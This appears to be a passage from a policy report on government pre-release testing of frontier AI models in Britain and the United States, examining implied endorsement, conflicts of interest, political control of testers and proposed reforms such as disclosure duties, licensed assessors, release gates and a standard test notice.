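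The renaming probably didn't make the hiring problem much worse. A recruiter who bought o1 in December 2024 because two safety institutes had tested it would already have been wrong to think they had tested it for bias. The gap between the institutes' names and their published tests was arguably wider then, because both had "safety" in their names and the UK institute's mandate covered bias.

The British institute's new name should be least likely to mislead readers about its hacking tests, because "security" describes what the testers do. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, and readers who take that as a finding about security have understood it correctly.

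The new name implies a narrower endorsement than the old one, but the buyers most likely to act on an endorsement are now more likely to infer one. Hospitals and banks ask their suppliers to show that a product is secure, meaning that intruders can't use it to get at their records. The British test of GPT-5.5 instead measured how well the model could attack other people's networks and how easily a user could talk it into doing so. An IT manager who has to confirm that a product is secure could easily take a test by the AI Security Institute as that confirmation, and would have been less likely to do so when the body was called a safety institute.

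The American body's 2025 name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a similar problem. Someone who hears that the center tested a model may suppose that the model met a standard, but there was no public standard for release. The word "safety" in its earlier name sounded more like an aspiration.

There is currently slightly more reason to think the new names mislead than that they help, but the evidence is a policy database and some headlines, with nothing from customers themselves. An inexpensive survey that varied only the name of the testing body would settle the question.

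### Britain's agreements with the companies it tests

Even a perfectly understood test deserves trust only if the testers can report findings that their ministers or the companies would rather not hear. In 2023 the British government said it saw a key role for itself in evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. They would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and the government said it would seek further agreements with leading AI companies to raise productivity. In the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and that Anthropic would continue working with the institute on evaluations. The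 government has since announced that OpenAI would expand its British office and work with government departments.

A government that hopes to improve its services with a company's product has a reason to want that product to look good, but as a future customer it also has a reason to want an honest test. The agreement with Anthropic belonged to a different part of government, the Sovereign AI unit, and the announcement gave that unit no say over test results.

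Microsoft's May 2026 agreement is with the institute itself and covers research on dangerous capabilities, safeguard testing and how society can withstand harm from AI. This kind of closeness is harder to avoid, because testers who depend on voluntary access have to get along with the companies that grant it.

The institute published the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra while the government was courting OpenAI. This is the best evidence against the worry that the institute is afraid of upsetting the companies, though outsiders cannot check whether it softened or withheld other findings.

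The institute now answers to the Cabinet Office, which also leads on AI strategy and on getting the civil service to use AI. The old department also combined promotion with testing, so the conflict of interest isn't new, but the move brings the two roles closer together.

### Who runs the American center

The American center has far weaker protection. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets. In April 2026 the center's director lost the job within days of getting it, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

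The account of staff reporting informally to a White House office rests on two former officials who asked not to be named. It has alarmed critics, who told the Associated Press in November that they feared the White House would politicise the center's decisions and might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these posts.

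According to the account that Reuters relayed in October, the three senior staff whom the administration planned to move would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Cairncross was also reportedly among the officials who told the center to pause its public reports. If these accounts are right, the two men can press a company to hold back a model, supervise the people who test it, and influence whether the public learns the result.

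No altered finding is publicly known. Informal reporting is worrying partly because it would leave little trace of any alteration. Without a written reporting line, a tester may not know whether someone has the authority to make an awkward request.

Defenders of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

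The argument about prominence is stronger than it first sounds, because it addresses one objection to government testing, that a bad result would change nothing. A small office inside a standards agency may find something alarming and struggle to get anyone to act, whereas Kratsios and Cairncross can call a chief executive. The public also has little to lose in the short run, because the center had published no report devoted to an American model since 2024.

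But a test doesn't deserve more credit outside government just because it matters more inside it. Customers would have to trust that officials acted on the findings, and for reasons to do with the model. That is hard to trust after the Fable 5 affair, which took place against the background of a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic. The extra money also hadn't arrived by November. Carson had said in June 2025 that the challenge for lawmakers was to give the center "sufficient resources and authority", and OpenAI has asked policymakers for the same thing.

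### The security agency that sets the bar and judges the jump

In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objected that the June 2026 order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the hacking standard and decide which models count as "covered" under it.

One risk of the double role is that the benchmark misses a kind of attack. Every model good at that attack would then fall below the threshold, and only the people who wrote the benchmark would be able to notice. They could also move the threshold after seeing a result they didn't like. Liu makes a similar complaint about the "trusted partners" who get models before the public. The order sets no public criteria for choosing them, so an outsider can't tell whether a company was left out for a good reason.

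Many respected agencies, however, both set standards and test against them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does this for cars, and few drivers think less of its five-star ratings as a result. But its standards and data are public, so carmakers, journalists and rival laboratories can find its mistakes. The hacking benchmark is secret, so the security agency has to find its own mistakes.

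Keeping the hacking benchmark secret is defensible, because publishing it would show developers what to tune for and might give attackers ideas. Liu asks for qualified outside assessors to check the evaluation standards and for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, but not for the benchmark to be published or for the agencies to give up the final decision. Until outsiders can check the standards, a company whose model isn't labelled "covered" can truthfully say that the government assessed it and found it below the threshold, and nobody outside the agency can say whether the threshold was in the right place.

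## Ways to test without appearing to approve

Liu wants outsiders to check the security agency's threshold. Other reformers want developers to publish more or officials to be able to refuse a release, and some critics would rather the government stayed away from unreleased models. Hardly any of them aim to prevent implied endorsement, but each proposal weakens a different premise of the charge that testing implies it. The premises are that a launch publicizes a test but not its limits, that audiences take the news as approval, and that a bad result changes neither the launch nor what the public hears.

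| Proposal | Would the limits reach the public? | Would fewer people infer approval? | Would a bad result matter? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on how developers cite tests | Sometimes | Probably | No | Companies gain less by taking part |
| A duty to publish basic facts | Yes, if people see them | Yes, when the facts are bad | It would change what the public hears | Attackers may learn something |
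| Outside assessors | Only if they publish | Perhaps not | Only if officials act on it | Time and money |
| A gate set by law | Not necessarily | No, but the inference would be correct | Yes | Delay, and a state that answers for what it approves |
| Testing only after release | There would be no test to cite at launch | Yes, at launch | Only later | Harm may come before the test |

### Limits on what a developer may say

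Securities law forbids companies to tell buyers that registration means approval. The institutes could adopt a similar rule without a new law by adding a clause to their access agreements that sets out what a developer may say about a test. The developer would clear its launch wording with the institute. If it still implied approval, the institute would correct it publicly and could end the arrangement.

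NIST, which houses the US center, already limits how its other customers can use its test results, but nobody seems to have proposed such a rule for AI models. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of results or reports*, a NIST result applies only to the specimen tested, at the time of the test. Customers may not use it to suggest that NIST endorses them, or advertise it to sell a product. The rule seems to have been written for measuring instruments and may not cover AI models. If it did, Anthropic would have had trouble saying, when it announced Fable 5's return, that the center's researchers had found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

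Under a similar rule in Britain, a financial firm may not claim, "expressly or by implication", that its regulator, the FCA, has approved any aspect of its affairs. The firm may explain fairly and clearly that it is authorised, and it may cite a specific approval that the FCA has given in writing, which keeps the scope of the approval clear. Under the same rule, an AI developer could quote an institute's written finding but not its own favourable summary of a conversation with the testers.

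The U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (2019), from the law on securities exchanges, says that no action "or failure to act" by the regulator counts as approval. The US center publishes on Chinese models but not American ones, so its customers could benefit from a similar reminder that its silence about a model is not approval.

Such rules would take away part of a company's reward for cooperating, and some companies might stop sending models. That risk looks modest, since companies could still truthfully say that the test took place. The bigger weakness is that the rules bind only developers. They would not have applied to Kevin Hassett, who compared testing to drug approval as a White House official, or to the broadcaster that told Germans the White House had "cleared" GPT-5.6. The rules also would not make bad results any more public.

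### Publishing the basic facts

Customers need to know at least what the testers examined, which version they had, how long they had it, and which problems were unresolved at release. If the institute had a duty to publish, it would record this when it finished testing. The developer could give a reason and ask the institute to leave out a detail, and the institute would publish the account on the day the model went on sale.

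Many groups want something like this, usually as part of a larger package. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for mandatory evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent" in a September letter that Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute also signed. A month later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that frontier developers disclose potential risks and what they have done about them. Her framework has no legislative text and does not settle the penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

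California, New York and Illinois already have transparency laws for frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi expects how California implements its law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

The most detailed federal text is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. By launch, a developer would have to publish a report giving the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. It could not knowingly "convey a false impression" of either, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for doing so. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to the securities rule, but it covers only the report, not the developer's advertisements or interviews. The developer also wouldn't have to disclose which build the testers had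 or for how long. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the report wouldn't have to cover discrimination by a hiring tool.

Disclosure can help attackers, so the bill lets developers black out passages to protect safety or trade secrets. They must say what kind of material is missing and why, and send the full version to the Commerce Department. An institute could also describe an unfixed problem in broad terms ("safeguards against misuse") and give the details once the developer has fixed it.

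A developer might respond by offering less access, so that testers find less to publish. Charnock and colleagues list embarrassment from published findings among the risks companies take when they open up their models. Publishing the length of the test slightly discourages developers from restricting access, because a test of only three days, for example, would look bad in a launch announcement.

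The duty would remove part of the third premise. The launch would still go ahead after a bad result, but customers would hear about the result in time to act on it.

### Assessors between the developer and the government

In the Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 proposal, Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint as assessors some federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for the government under contract, and the terms of their funding restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would do the technical checking and report to officials with security clearances, who would make the final decision. Liu models this arrangement on FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use. The Federation's *A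 National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes a federally funded research and development centre for the Commerce Department.

Liu admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because these centres already have the staff and secure buildings. But they would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department pays them and also includes the NSA, whose threshold they would be checking.

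The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that is enough. A summary and a redacted report would be due within 30 days of the original report.

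The bill gives verifiers a good reason to be candid. A verifier can lose its licence if it vouches for a model that turns out to be dangerous, unless it had reported the fault and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so victims would have little hope of winning damages from a careless verifier.

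Neither version does much to stop people inferring approval. Americans in the Gallup survey preferred independent experts to the government as testers, so an outside assessor's name might lend a launch more credibility than the center's. Under the House bill, officials would license a verifier only after finding its methods adequate, so a developer could advertise that a federally licensed organisation had verified its safety practices. That sounds much more like approval than "tested by the government".

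### A gate that can close

A law can require testing without giving anyone the power to block a release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines starting at $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026).

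These penalties are for withholding a model from the testers, not for a bad result. If every developer had to submit every model, all 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable models in the invented batch would carry the "tested" label. A buyer who saw the label should still be 90% confident that the model was acceptable. But many people would assume that a model on sale after a compulsory test had passed it, so this kind of law could make the second premise truer than it is now.

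A real gate requires a decision. In the scheme that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches, regulators would look at independent tests and either authorise a model or send it back for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. *Certified Safe* (2024) works out a fuller version, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft:

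1. A developer planning a training run above a set size applies for permission to start, with estimates of what the model will be able to do.
2. While training goes on, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them against the list.
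4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions under which the developer may release it.

The proposal acknowledges difficulties, including writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that reliably show a model meets them. Without that list and those experiments, officials would approve models on weak evidence.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it judged unsafe, with a right of appeal to the federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk,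 giving reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. Other models could go on sale without permission.

Giving officials the power to block a model's release would not remove the implied endorsement. Officials who can refuse a model and let it through have judged it good enough, whatever they say afterwards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitation on endorsements* says that when NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency, certifies a distributor, it does not endorse the distributor's products. Buyers would be right to ignore a disclaimer like that on a model that officials could have blocked. Unlike in the present system, though, the public could find out who approved the model and what standard they applied.

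How much the approval is worth depends on the tests. In the worked example, a buyer could be 97.7% confident because officials approved only 20% of unacceptable models. Suppose the tests miss more, and officials approve 60%. The buyer's confidence should then be

855 / (855 + 60) ≈ 0.934.

Someone who assumed the stricter gate would be about four points too confident, this time because officials had told them so.

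The main objections are delay and responsibility. Companies pushed back against the 90-day window in an early draft of the June order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that industry insiders wanted something closer to two weeks, and that officials working on the order deliberately avoided anything people could interpret as government licensing or approval. Their caution is understandable, since a minister or commissioner who approves a model will be asked about it after the first disaster. Fear of that may make officials too slow, or reluctant to admit later that they were wrong.

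Giving the government a deadline to block a model doesn't avoid implied approval. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, so a drug could reach the market because the agency was too busy to review it in time. With a similar deadline for AI models, some would be approved without anyone deciding to approve them.

Supporters answer that a voluntary system works only while companies want it to. A Just Security article points out that the June order doesn't address a lab that is reckless or changes its mind. The article also argues that the order's hacking benchmark solves the technical problem that had made compulsory approval look unworkable. The benchmark may solve that problem for hacking, but it doesn't for biology or loss of control.

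### Testing later, or not at all

If the institutes tested models only after release, developers could not use the institutes' credibility to promote a launch. The institutes could buy access like any other customer instead of asking developers for it, and they would test the version that people use. The US center already tests Chinese open-weight models after release.

Charnock and colleagues concede that keeping outsiders away until launch best protects a company's secrets. But testers would then face the public safeguards, which can hide what a model can do, and limits on how many requests they may send. They would also find dangerous abilities too late for the developer to reconsider the release, and if it had published the weights, nobody could recall the model. Defenders would lose the head start that the June order was meant to give them.

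Nobody prominent seems to argue for abolishing the tests, but some critics want officials to do less before release. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the executive order for rejecting licensing but worried that he saw signs in it of a growing government role in choosing "trusted partners". A Hoover Institution essay called the order better than the draft Trump had withdrawn, but said the thinking behind it rested on a "dangerous confusion".

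If governments stopped testing models, no one would mistake a test for approval, but customers would lose the repairs that testers prompt, such as the ones OpenAI made to its agent.

### A notice of about sixty words

Limits on what developers say and a duty to publish would work well together. Developers could be allowed to use an institute's name only alongside a short notice written by the institute. NIST already controls one of its marks in this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Referencing NVLAP accreditation*, laboratories that NIST accredits may use its logo only to announce their accredited status or on reports of work within the scope of the accreditation.

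For an invented model with a problem like GPT-5.5's, the notice might read:

> The AI Security Institute tested an earlier build of Model X for eight working days in March. It tested only hacking ability and safeguards against hacking. Testers got past the safeguards. The developer has since changed them, but the Institute has not tested the changes. The Institute did not judge whether Model X is safe and could not have stopped its release.

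The notice gives the four basic facts alongside the news of the test, so the first premise fails wherever the notice appears in full. Journalists would still shorten it, which is a reason to put the failed safeguards in the middle, in a five-word sentence that a reporter can copy.

The second premise is harder to remove. Research on supplements suggests that readers skip statements about what an agency didn't do, so the notice's last sentence is probably the weakest and "Testers got past the safeguards" the most effective. When the testers find nothing, that sentence becomes "Testers did not get past the safeguards", and the notice starts to sound like praise. The institute could add how long testers took to get past earlier models' safeguards. If they had usually taken two weeks, readers would see that eight days without success proved little.

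As for the third premise, the notice would not stop a launch, but a bad result would change what customers read on launch day. This works only if the institute issues a notice for every model it tests. Otherwise a developer with an embarrassing result could leave the institute out of its announcement without customers knowing. A public list of completed tests would reveal the omission, but the British government would first have to stop refusing to say which models it has received.

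An American notice would need a different last sentence because, after the summer of 2026, the center could not tell customers that the government had no way to stop a release. Instead, the center would have to say whether anyone in the government had asked the developer to wait, and why.
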